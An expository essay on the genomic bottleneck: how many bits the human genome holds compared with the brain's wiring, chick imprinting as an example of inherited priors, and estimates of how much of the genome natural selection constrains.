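# The genomic bottleneck: whether evolution passes on learning rules or learned knowledge

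## Genomes, synapses and bits: the background

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the small amount of information a genome can hold and the far larger amount needed to list a brain's connections. The term comes from *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. In nine months, a fertilised human egg develops into a baby whose brain has roughly a hundred billion nerve cells. A list of the connections between those cells would take up several hundred thousand times the space available in the egg's DNA, so evolution must pass on something much more compact than a finished brain.

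Researchers have not settled whether the genome's instructions for the brain are mostly for building circuits that already work at birth or mostly for learning. Zador treats the question as the latest round of the debate over nature and nurture, which he traces back to Plato and Aristotle. AI researchers have taken it up too, because they want to know whether evolution did for humans what the first phase of training does for a language model.

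### The size of the human genome

DNA is shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two chemical units from a set of four, written as A, C, G and T. A pairs only with T, and C only with G, so each half of a rung determines the other. That is why scientists write a genome as a single string of letters, as the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) explains in its glossary entry *Base Pair* (2025). A gene is a stretch of that string that usually codes for a protein or part of one. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the code for those proteins occupies only 1.5 per cent of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Gene* (2026). Some of the rest controls when and where cells make the proteins, and biologists disagree about how much of the remainder does anything.

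A bit is the amount of storage that can hold one of two values, 0 or 1. Four letters need two bits each (00, 01, 10, 11), and eight bits make a byte. The UCSC Genome Browser, a public archive at the University of California, Santa Cruz, distributes a complete human sequence of 3,117,292,070 letters, with one copy of each chromosome. The sum is then short:

3,117,292,070 letters × 2 bits = 6.23 billion bits = 779 million bytes, or about 0.78 gigabytes.

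The archive also offers this sequence in a file format that uses two bits per letter. UCSC's download page lists the file at 775M, close to the calculated size.

Most other figures for the size of the genome describe the same quantity under a different convention. Zador gives "about 1 GB" as a rounded upper limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), spoke of "three gigabytes of DNA", which is roughly the size of the genome as an ordinary text file. Text files use eight bits per letter, but DNA has only four letters and needs two bits for each, so three quarters of such a file is padding. The science blogger Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), counts both parents' sets of chromosomes and gets about 1.5 gigabytes. The two sets are nearly identical, so the second adds little new information.

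All these numbers measure storage space, which is only an upper limit on information. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest set of instructions that produces it. Dynomight gives the example of a string of twelve billion zeros, which is very long but has a tiny description length because a few words describe it completely. The genome's description length is much closer to its full size. Dynomight reports that the best compression programs shrink a single copy by only about 25 per cent when they have no other human genome to refer to, which would leave a little under 0.6 gigabytes. The largest of these figures is about five times the smallest, so the choice between them matters little next to a shortfall of several hundred thousand times.

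### Synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own if those signals add up to enough. One neuron passes a signal to another at a junction called a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much a signal from the first neuron raises or lowers the activity of the second. What a brain does depends on which neurons connect and how strongly, and Zador calls both together "wiring".

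An artificial neural network is a computer program with a loosely similar design. Its units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that multiplies any number passing along it. The weight corresponds to synaptic strength, and a weight of zero is equivalent to having no synapse. If each of *N* units connects to every unit, the network has *N*² weights plus one threshold per unit, so a network of a thousand units has about a million numbers to set. Training adjusts these numbers. Once they are saved in a file, anyone with the file can run an exact copy of the network.

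Animals have no such file. An animal's synapses die with it, and its offspring must grow new ones from DNA.

### Evolution as the outer loop, learning as the inner loop

Zador describes two nested optimisation processes. The outer loop is evolution. Each iteration takes one generation and changes the genome, with the number of offspring an individual leaves as feedback. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, in which experience changes synapses directly. Evolution can change synapses only by altering the DNA from which they grow, and what an animal learns is not written back into its DNA. Parents can teach their young, but the young still have to learn through their own inner loop.

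The word "learning" causes some confusion because machine-learning researchers use it for the whole process that turns a network's random starting weights into useful ones, while neuroscientists use it only for changes that come from an animal's own experience. The growth of the retina according to inherited rules is therefore not learning in the neuroscientists' sense. Zador concludes that training an artificial network does what evolution and learning together do in animals, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

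Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each next word or word fragment, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that the model picks up knowledge during pretraining and, separately, develops internal circuits for solving problems and for learning from the text in front of it.

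### Four things a genome could pass on

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that a learning system can be divided into an architecture, a learning algorithm, initial weights, and a reward or cost function that defines what it trains towards. Inheritance can be divided similarly, since a genome could pass on a list of finished connections, wiring rules, learning rules, reward signals, or any mixture of these.

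A newly hatched chick has to stay close to its mother, who protects it. She also directs its behaviour and softens its reactions to stress for up to three months, according to *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024). So the chick must somehow pick her out from everything else in view.

Suppose first that the chick inherits a list of finished connections. Its genome would specify every synapse in a circuit that detects a hen and moves the legs towards her. The chick would need no experience, but it could recognise only hens in general, because its ancestors had no chance to adapt to the looks of this particular hen. Very small nervous systems may come close to being wired this way. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain,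 and Zador accepts that its genome has room for a complete lookup table of these connections.

A wiring rule is an inherited instruction that fixes many connections at once, such as "cells of type A connect to nearby cells of type B". Cells can carry out such a rule using proteins on their surfaces. When a cell with one protein touches a cell with the matching one, they form a synapse. In Zador's limiting case, the nervous system is a grid, and the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies every connection, however many neurons there are. In the chick, a wiring rule might link cells that respond to a pair of eyes above a beak with cells that start the legs walking. The chick would behave much as it would with the list, but the rule would take far fewer bits to encode.

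A learning rule, or plasticity rule, specifies how connections between neurons change with experience. For example, a chick's rule might be to strengthen whichever synapses are active while a conspicuous object is in view during the first days after hatching. Because this rule contains no information about hens, a chick with this rule alone would learn to recognise its mother in detail if she were the object in view, but would attach itself just as firmly to something else in her place.

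A reward signal marks some situations as good or bad for the animal. The chick's brain might register warmth and the nearness of something large and moving as good, and their loss as bad. This signal contains no information about how to walk or what the chick's mother looks like. It affects learning only when combined with a learning rule, which reinforces whatever the chick did just before things improved. Reward signals can also take very little information to specify. Patel remarked to Marblestone that a reward function can be a single line of code.

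Actual chicks inherit a mixture of knowledge and learning rules. They form attachments through filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns the features of a conspicuous object, normally its mother, by seeing it soon after hatching. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) reports that a chick needs as little as 15 minutes of exposure, and that chicks in the laboratory imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays. Their ancestors gained nothing by following plastic cylinders, so that preference must be learned.

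Yet chicks have some visual preferences before they have seen anything. For *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), researchers hatched and reared chicks in darkness, then showed them animations made only of moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a living animal. They did so even when the animal was a cat, so the preference they had inherited was much less specific than one for their mother or even for hens. In other experiments, dark-reared chicks were drawn to the head and neck of a stuffed fowl, and later work narrowed the attraction to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

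Brain lesions partly separate what the chick inherits from what it learns. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed the IMM, a region of the chick's forebrain that imprinting depends on. Chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it. Chicks that had trained with a stuffed jungle fowl kept some of their preference, which suggests that the attraction to fowl-like features depends on tissue outside the IMM.

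It is harder to tell whether that attraction comes from wiring or from reward. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* (2022) describes chicks that repeatedly approach a conspicuous moving object and then develop a preference for it. Either a fixed circuit from eye to leg or an inner signal that makes closeness rewarding would produce that behaviour, so watching the chicks approach does not distinguish the two.

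### Priors

The chick's early leanings are an example of a prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any data and which makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Zador illustrates the idea with a number puzzle. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But a formula with enough free parameters can fit those four numbers and then continue to 42, or to anything else. People who answer 10 already prefer simple formulas. Every learner needs a preference of some kind, because without one it has no basis for choosing between continuations that fit the data equally well.

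Priors range from the specific, such as a preference for faces, to the general, such as a preference for simplicity. A prior also shapes what the learner later learns. Chicks that imprint on an object they were already inclined to approach develop a stronger preference for it than chicks that imprint on a less attractive one. In a farmyard, a chick that approaches moving things with eyes and a beak will mostly look at its mother during the hours when its learning rule is active.

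The ability to learn may also involve more than a simple rule. *Filial Imprinting* (2026) reports that ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred a new pair of matching objects to one that did not match. They had learned a relation and not just a picture. The ducklings' brains must already have been able to register sameness, since a few days of life left little time to learn that from scratch.

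### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who invoke the genomic bottleneck usually draw one of two conclusions. The first is that the genome of a large-brained animal encodes rules rather than a list of connections. The second is that those rules carry ways of learning rather than knowledge. Patel put the second to Karpathy when he said of evolution, "It gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge."

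The first claim rests on counting, which limits how much a genome can pass on but leaves open what kind of information that is. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a rule can contain knowledge. If a chick's wiring sends it towards eyes above a beak, its genome holds a fact about what parents look like, in compact form. And 0.78 gigabytes is a lot of space by some standards, enough for more than a thousand novels in plain text.

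Zador is the main source of the argument that the genome must encode rules, yet he holds that most animal behaviour is innate, which is nearly the opposite of what Patel concludes. He bases his case for innateness on how well animals function at birth or soon after, such as the colt that can walk within hours. He considers the size of the genome only afterwards, to work out in what form it could hold those inborn abilities. He still gives learning a large role. Young rats, he points out, form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is inborn, but the content of each map comes from the place itself.

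The line between knowledge and ways of learning is not always sharp either. A reward signal that responds to faces contains information about faces and also steers learning. So the second claim is best read as being about what share of an animal's eventual abilities was present before it learned anything, and what share the inner loop had to supply. Researchers can't calculate these shares from the size of the genome, so they have to measure what animals, or artificial networks built under a similar limit, can do before they have any experience of their own.

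## The counting argument and what follows from it

Biologists compared the number of genes with the complexity of the brain decades before Zador named the mismatch, and they drew quite different conclusions. Much of the disagreement arose because they counted different things and meant different things by "knowledge".

### Too few genes

In the 1970s the French neuroscientists Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin proposed that a developing brain grows more synapses than it will keep, and that activity in the network determines which ones survive. They were partly responding to an apparent shortage of genes. Changeux (2012) points out in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* that mice, rats, monkeys and humans all have between 20,000 and 25,000 genes, yet he estimates that a mouse has 40 million neurons and a human 50 to 100 billion. He thinks a few genetic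 changes lengthened human development, so that about half of the adult brain's connections form after birth, when experience can affect which ones last.

A constant number of genes is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Ten more rounds of cell division turn one cell into 1,024, so a small change in when cells stop dividing could give an animal about a thousand times as many neurons without any new genes.

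Psychologists took up the question in the 1990s. In *Rethinking innateness*, Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) argue against the view that infants have inborn knowledge of grammar, physics or other people's minds. They accept that the genome constrains the timing of development and the brain's architecture, meaning its types of neuron, its layers and the routes between its regions. But they think it highly unlikely that the genome fixes the fine pattern of synapses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Since they define knowledge as a specific pattern of synaptic connections, they conclude that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate.

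Jeffrey Elman later cited, in *Origins of language* (1999), Calow's 1976 estimate that a full description of the adult human body needs 5 × 10²⁸ bits, compared with about 10⁹ bits in the genome. The estimate covers the type, position and connections of each of the body's 100 trillion cells, which works out at 500 trillion bits per cell, far more than such a description could need. It also covers the whole body, so if it showed that people do not inherit their brain wiring, it would also show that they do not inherit their hands. Elman had better evidence from experiments in which researchers moved fetal cortex from one region to another, or sent signals from the eyes to the cortex that normally handles hearing. The tissue developed properties that suited its new inputs.

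The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave the argument its popular form in *Human Natures* (2000), where he called it the "gene shortage". The Times Higher Education review *Evolution and the football hooligan* gives the book's ratio as about a billion nerve connections per gene. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, add that humans have only three times as many genes as fruit flies. They find it hard to believe that those few extra genes determine whether people start charities or compose sonatas, and they attribute such behavior mostly to the environment, especially culture.

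They also consider the objection that a few genes could, in theory, program millions of behaviours. A modest number of genes determines a person's height, even though height depends on the precise stacking of millions of cells. Genes start a process, they write, much as a mountain stream entering a floodplain starts a delta with many branches. They reply that behaviour programmed this way would be very stereotyped, and that evolution could hardly alter one branch of the delta by changing the stream, because most genes affect several traits at once.

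This reply is more interesting than the argument about a shortage of genes, but it no longer depends on the number of genes. It would also rule out differences that evolution has produced. In a comment published with the article, the anthropologist Edward Hagen observed that natural selection somehow "programmed" uteruses in females but not in males. Behaviour can change separately too. Zador cites closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

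Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist then at New York University, answered Ehrlich in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). According to Simpatico's review of the book, he argues that genes provide options and that a cell's surroundings, including proteins produced by other genes, influence which options it takes. Marcus uses "IFs" for the conditions that switch a gene on, in a passage on Goodreads' *The Birth of the Mind Quotes*. Because these conditions combine, the number of genes is a poor guide to the number of possible outcomes. Thirty-seven genes, each either on or off, have about 137 billion combinations, enough to give every neuron in the brain its own label. Something must still determine which labels connect to which, but the example shows why a fair comparison has to measure both the genome and the brain's wiring in bits.

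Early writers were careless about how many bits the genome holds. Ellis (1998), reviewing *Rethinking Innateness*, put it at about 10⁵, which is one ten-thousandth of Elman's figure and close to the number of genes biologists then expected to find.

### Zador's calculation

Zador starts with 10¹¹ neurons and at least a thousand synapses per neuron, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Suppose that the genome lists them neuron by neuron. Each entry must name the neuron at the far end of the synapse, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37, because each bit halves the number of candidates. So the full list needs

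10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

The list records only which connections exist. Zador allows a few extra bits per synapse for its strength, but he suspects strengths are not very precise, since synapses are noisy.

The human genome holds 6.23 billion bits, so the list is about 600,000 times too long. Zador describes the genome as "at least six orders of magnitude too small", a factor of a million or more, but his inputs give slightly less. He may have divided the list by the genome's three billion letters instead of its bits, which gives 1.2 million. The larger factor could still be right, because a thousand synapses per neuron is a low estimate. Changeux puts the human total at around 10¹⁵ connections, ten times what that estimate implies.

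A list of this kind also wastes some space. It puts each neuron's targets in a particular order, and the order means nothing, since a neuron that connects to A and B is the same as one that connects to B and A. A better count treats the brain as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Among *N* neurons there are *N*² possible arrows, and a given brain has *S* of them. When *S* is much smaller than *N*², the number of different graphs is approximately

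(*N*²)ˢ / *S*! ≈ (e*N*²/*S*)ˢ

Dividing by *S*! removes the order of the arrows. The second step uses Stirling's approximation, which replaces *S*! with (*S*/e)ˢ, where e is about 2.718. The number of bits needed to pick out one graph is the base-2 logarithm of this number:

*S* log₂(e*N*²/*S*)

With *N* = 10¹¹ and *S* = 10¹⁴, the ratio *N*²/*S* is 10⁸, and the formula gives 28 bits per synapse. The total falls to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits and the shortfall to a factor of 450,000. The numbering of the neurons is also arbitrary, but ignoring it reduces the total by only about another 0.1 per cent.

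Limiting each neuron to nearby partners would save more than that. If each neuron could reach only 10,000 neighbours and connected to 1,000 of them, specifying which ones would take about 4.7 bits per synapse. The full description would still be about 75,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) later made the comparison for the cortex alone in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They assume 10¹⁰ neurons and at least 10¹⁵ bits, and put the genome's shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude. Koulakov gives 280 terabytes for the cortex and a 400,000-fold compression in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*.

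| What the estimate covers | Bits | Multiple of the genome's 6.23 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 10¹⁴ synapses in a list (Zador) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |
| The same brain as a graph | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 450,000 |
| A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses, as a graph | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4,000,000 |
| Cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 10¹⁵ | 160,000 |
| Cortex (Koulakov) | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 360,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 25, and any of them is enough to exclude a complete list.

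### Where a list would fit

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard exception to the counting argument. Shuvaev and colleagues give its genome as about 10⁸ letters, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connects to which has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Encoded as a graph, its roughly 7,000 synapses need only about 36,000 bits, less than one five-thousandth of the genome's capacity.

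A worm's genome has room for a table of its neural connections, but that does not show that it contains one. Genetically identical worms are wired almost alike, and either a table or a set of precise wiring rules would produce that similarity.

The same formula gives a rough limit on how many neurons' connections a genome could list. If each neuron has a thousand synapses, a genome the size of the human one could list the connections of just under 600,000 neurons, provided it encoded nothing else. Changeux's mouse has 40 million neurons, far more than that limit. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, while the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

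### What the count rules out

There are at most 2 to the power of 6.23 billion genomes of human length, but about 2 to the power of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ ways to wire 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁴ synapses. Genomes of this length can therefore specify almost none of those wirings exactly, and they cannot encode an arbitrary wiring that has no pattern to exploit.

The counting argument doesn't rule out that real brains belong to the tiny minority of wirings that have short descriptions. A short description can produce something enormous. For example, a program of a few hundred characters can print the first billion digits of π. Those digits pass the usual tests for randomness, so someone who found them in a file without knowing their origin would probably conclude that they had no shorter description. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate the length of an object's shortest description.

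The mathematics of description length does set a limit in the other direction. An object can be more complex than the program and data that produce it by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the machine. Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, neuroscientists in Zurich, apply this to the brain in their part of DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues (2016), *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"*. They estimate that a record of every human synapse on every day of a life would take about 10²² bytes. Since the embryo builds itself from roughly a gigabyte of genetic information, they expect the record to be hugely redundant. They recommend that anatomists look for the rules of connection before trying to map every synapse.

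The advice is sensible, but the argument for it is incomplete, because experience and chance also add information to the adult brain. A day-by-day record of synapses, for example, would show many effects of experience. The limit on the brain's complexity depends on the genome, experience and chance together, so a gigabyte of DNA does not imply that an adult brain has only a gigabyte's worth of complexity.

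Chance affects the wiring of a nervous system more than one might expect. Changeux describes a fish, *Poecilia formosa*, that reproduces without mixing genes from two parents, so researchers can compare genetically identical individuals. Electron microscopy showed that particular motor neurons branched differently in different individuals, and even on the left and right sides of the same fish. Yet the fish all swim the same way. A complete description of one fish's nervous system would therefore need bits to record all these accidental branches, even though they don't affect how it swims.

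The 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits are the length of an uncompressed list. Some of that length is repetition, which rules can generate, and some is accident. Nobody knows how much remains once both are removed, so the 600,000-fold shortfall does not measure how much of the brain's contents must come from experience.

### What else an egg inherits

Brain development depends on DNA, on the proteins, membranes and gene-reading machinery in the fertilised egg, and on the embryo's surroundings, which are much like those its ancestors grew in. If the egg's other contents and these surroundings carried a lot of information about the brain's wiring, counting letters of DNA would understate how much information one generation passes to the next.

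The egg acts on the genome much as a computer runs a program. A program can be shorter if the computer already has the right commands built in, and in this sense the genome alone does not fully describe an animal. But the egg could close Zador's gap only if it held hundreds of terabytes of information about which neuron connects to which, in a form that mothers copy reliably and natural selection can alter. No known part of an egg stores such information, and much of the egg's machinery is a product of the mother's genes.

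An animal's surroundings can supply a great deal of detail that the animal then doesn't have to inherit. A chick's genome doesn't have to encode what its mother looks like, because the chick will almost always be able to see her. Elman allows for this by defining an outcome as innate if biology significantly constrains it, given the inputs that the environment normally provides.

Growth can also turn a small set of instructions into a pattern that seems to need a much larger set. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that genetic information unfolds over time as an organism grows, and that there may be no shortcut to the result. He compares this with Rule 110, a tiny rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Its patterns are so intricate that in general the only way to find out what comes next is to run it. The limit on description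 length still holds, because the rule, the starting row and the number of steps describe the pattern completely. But someone who had a complete genome and no way of simulating development could not read the wiring directly from it.

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney go further, proposing that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism. They liken this model to a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. When the network is trained on images, the encoder reduces each picture to a short string of numbers, and the decoder turns such strings back into pictures. After training on photographs of faces, the decoder can draw faces that appear in none of them. Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution to the encoder and development to the decoder. Their proposal would help explain why most traits depend on many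 genes, and why development usually succeeds despite small disturbances.

The encoder is only a loose analogy for evolution, because an encoder takes the picture as its input, whereas evolution cannot write a finished brain back into DNA. Selection only retains genomes whose brains did well enough. The decoder is a more helpful analogy, because a network that can draw faces contains information about faces even though it stores no individual face.

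### Compressed knowledge

Short wiring rules could let a genome encode knowledge as well as ways of learning. Mice react defensively when a dark shape expands above them, which probably helps them escape birds of prey, and Zador counts this response as innate. Suppose that one cell in a simplified mouse detects dark discs overhead, using input from a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that respond to darkness. Listing the million connection weights at eight bits each would take eight million bits. A wiring rule could do the same job by making inputs from inside a circle excite the cell and inputs from the surrounding ring inhibit it. That rule needs a position, two radii and two strengths, perhaps a few hundred bits in all. It is more than ten thousand times shorter than the list but contains the same information about what danger looks like.

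A compact rule can also specify learning. Besides the rule that wires a grid, Zador mentions another very short one, which is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. The grid rule produces fixed wiring, while the Go rule requires a long search in which the network improves by playing. Both fit easily into a genome, so genome size gives no reason to prefer either.

An inherited rule can both contain knowledge and guide learning. Marcus gives the example of honeybees, which navigate by the sun. The sun's compass direction changes during the day in a way that depends on place and season. A bee inherits a short function that describes this movement, so it only has to learn the values that fit its own surroundings.

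Fear of snakes in monkeys is a similar case, in which two sides describe the same experiments differently. Ehrlich and Feldman cite research by Susan Mineka and colleagues as evidence that other primates largely learn this fear. Hagen replies that laboratory-raised monkeys in those studies readily learned to fear toy snakes, but not toy rabbits or flowers. The monkeys did learn the fear, but they already had a readiness to learn it for snakes in particular. If the genome supplies that readiness, it holds some information about snakes without making any monkey afraid at birth.

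*Rethinking innateness* argues against innate knowledge, but its case depends heavily on how it defines knowledge. If knowledge is a pattern of synapses in the cortex, then an inherited rule is not yet knowledge, however reliably it produces the pattern. Elman, Bates and colleagues accept that constraints on architecture and timing might "highly favor the emergence of specific knowledge", but they would still not call that knowledge innate. This is a legitimate choice of words, but it does not change what an animal can do at birth, and the book itself mentions hoofed animals that can stand and run almost from birth.

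Measuring innateness in bits doesn't settle the matter either. In *Innateness and Emergentism*, Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) define innateness by how much information the genes contribute to an outcome. By that measure the imaginary mouse's detector is hardly innate, because it needs only a few hundred bits, even though the mouse can use it without practice. In *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998) say the real disagreement is over how rich the inherited part is and how specific it is to a subject such as language. An upper limit on the genome's size leaves a lot of room for either side to be right.

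Even so, people often take the bottleneck as support for learning. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, say that the genome specifies a process that "builds a brain capable of learning from environmental experience". They predict that animals under tighter genomic constraints should be more adaptable after birth, because learning must make up for whatever the genome cannot specify. But Shuvaev and colleagues, whom they cite for the underlying argument, set out to explain how a small genome could produce complex behaviour with minimal learning. Their examples include a spider's web and a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. They note that rules that merely repeat the same small circuit across the brain could not directly produce either one.

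Zador's view that most animal behaviour is innate supports the same conclusion, and he gives an evolutionary reason to expect it. Of two species that end up equally capable, one might perform at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, the first species will win, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a better final result, particularly where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

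This argument gives a reason for evolution to favour innate ability, but it does not show how much innate ability humans have. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. Someone could accept all his claims about spiders and squirrels and still think that most human abilities come from experience. The evidence for that would have to come from humans, since mouse and human genomes contain nearly the same number of bits.

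### Whether the limit is useful

Zador also suggests that the genome's small capacity may be an advantage, "a feature rather than a bug". The idea comes from machine learning, where a regulariser is anything that discourages a learner from fitting its data too closely. The learner becomes less able to match the data exactly, but also less likely to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. In Zador's number puzzle, allowing only straight lines would be a regulariser and would force the answer 10.

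A genome too small to list every connection might have a similar effect on evolution, favouring general wiring rules over detailed solutions to particular ancestors' problems. General rules are more likely to work in new conditions. Zador points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring. One basic circuit, with minor variations, may therefore serve many purposes.

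He cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as long as the human one, as evidence that the limit could have been looser. He reasons that if genomes can grow that large, the human genome's modest size may be useful and not simply unavoidable.

The lungfish shows that cells can store and copy far more DNA than humans have. But a human genome 40 times longer would still be more than 10,000 times too short to list the brain's connections, even if every letter were used to specify wiring, so compact rules would be needed at either length. At most, the comparison suggests that there was room for more detailed rules and that human ancestors managed without them.

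Genome length is a poor measure of information. Very large genomes contain many repeated sequences, and describing a thousand copies of a sequence takes barely more information than describing one. The lungfish could have 40 times as much DNA as a human without having 40 times as many instructions. The main constraint may be copying errors rather than storage. Every generation introduces new errors, and natural selection can remove only so many of them, which limits how many DNA letters a species can keep in working order, however long its genome is.

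## How much usable information the genome carries

Evolution preserves a stretch of DNA only if damage to it leaves its carriers with fewer offspring. Harmful mutations there become rarer over generations until they disappear, a process called purifying selection. Mutations elsewhere spread or vanish by chance, and most of the human genome appears to have been shaped by chance alone. Counting only the DNA under purifying selection reduces the genome's 0.78 gigabytes to about 60 to 85 megabytes, and that has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. The usable prior, meaning the information that selection maintains and that affects how a brain grows or learns, is smaller still, and nobody has measured it.

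### Constraint across species

Humans and mice have collected mutations separately since their last common ancestor. Where mutations do no harm, the two genomes should differ about as much as they do in functionless DNA. Researchers measure this baseline using ancestral repeats, the remains of sequences that copied themselves around the genome before the species split. A stretch with far fewer differences than the baseline is called "constrained", because selection must have removed some of the changes.

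Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions to estimate how much DNA is protected by selection. They lined up two genomes, marked every place where one had gained or lost letters, and measured the distances between neighbouring marks. If the marks fell at random, long stretches without any would be very rare. Real genomes have more of these stretches than chance would produce, and the excess gives the estimate.

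The answer depends on which species they compare. Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained letters, humans and dogs about 101 million, and humans and horses about 111 million. Closer relatives share more because DNA outside the protein-coding genes gains and loses its function fairly quickly, with half of it turning over in about 130 million years. Rands and colleagues extended this trend back to zero, as if comparing humans with themselves, and got 253 million letters, or 8.2 per cent of the genome:

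253 million letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 63 megabytes.

Their margin of error, 220 to 286 million letters, corresponds to 55 to 72 megabytes. The extrapolation is the weak point because it assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time. If the method overestimates the rate of turnover, the estimated total will also be too high.

The Zoonomia project compared many more species. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species, scored each human letter by how little it had changed across them, and compared the scores with those of ancestral repeats. At least 332 million letters, or 10.7 per cent of the genome, were more conserved than chance would explain (83 megabytes). They could identify only 101 million of these letters individually (25 megabytes), because estimating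 how many letters are conserved from the scores as a whole doesn't establish which ones they are.

Chris Ponting, who worked on the 2014 estimate, reviewed the new one in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023). He gives the share as 11.6 per cent because he divides the same 332 million letters by a shorter genome. More seriously, he notes that the method did not fully allow for differences in mutation rate between regions of the genome. A region that mutates slowly will look conserved even if it does nothing. The result also depends on which related species are available for comparison. The same method found 239 million constrained letters in the mouse and 359 million in the chimpanzee, and Christmas and colleagues could not tell whether the species really differ in how much of their DNA is constrained.

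A comparison within the primates gives a lower figure. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, found 157 million letters in constrained stretches, or 39 megabytes. Constraint is harder to detect among primates because they have had only about 65 million years to diverge, so a letter may be unchanged only because no mutation has hit it yet. But the comparison found functional sequences that wider ones miss, including more than 267,000 sites where gene-regulating proteins bind, which are constrained in primates but not in other placental mammals.

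The newest estimate uses differences between living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so a region with more rare variants than expected is probably under selection now. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, modelled this pattern, allowing for population history and local mutation rates. They infer that 7 to 9 per cent of mutations outside protein-coding sequence are harmful, counting any that reduce fitness by more than one part in 100,000. If we treat that as a share of letters, it comes to 54 to 69 megabytes. This is reassuringly close to the 2014 result, given that the method does not extrapolate across species, although it does have to distinguish very weak selection from none.

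### An upper limit from harmful mutations

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, tried to set a ceiling without comparing species. Every child carries new mutations. The more of the genome is functional, the more of those mutations do harm, and the more children people must have for the population to hold steady. If *n* letters are functional and each suffers a harmful mutation at rate *μ* per generation, average fitness is

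*w* = (1 − 2*μ*)ⁿ

and each person needs 1/*w* children on average. Graur takes two children per person, or four per couple, as the most a human population could sustain. He concludes that at most 15 per cent of the genome can be functional, or 117 megabytes. The abstract of *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* originally gave 25 per cent, but a *Corrigendum* (2019) restored a missing factor of 2 in the equation, which changed the numbers throughout.

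Graur was disputing the ENCODE project's claim that 80 per cent of the genome is functional, which it made because that share shows some biochemical activity. He calculated that if this were true, each couple would need at least 102 children, of whom all but two would die or fail to reproduce. *The Case for Junk DNA* had used similar reasoning to put the upper limit on the functional share at about 10 per cent.

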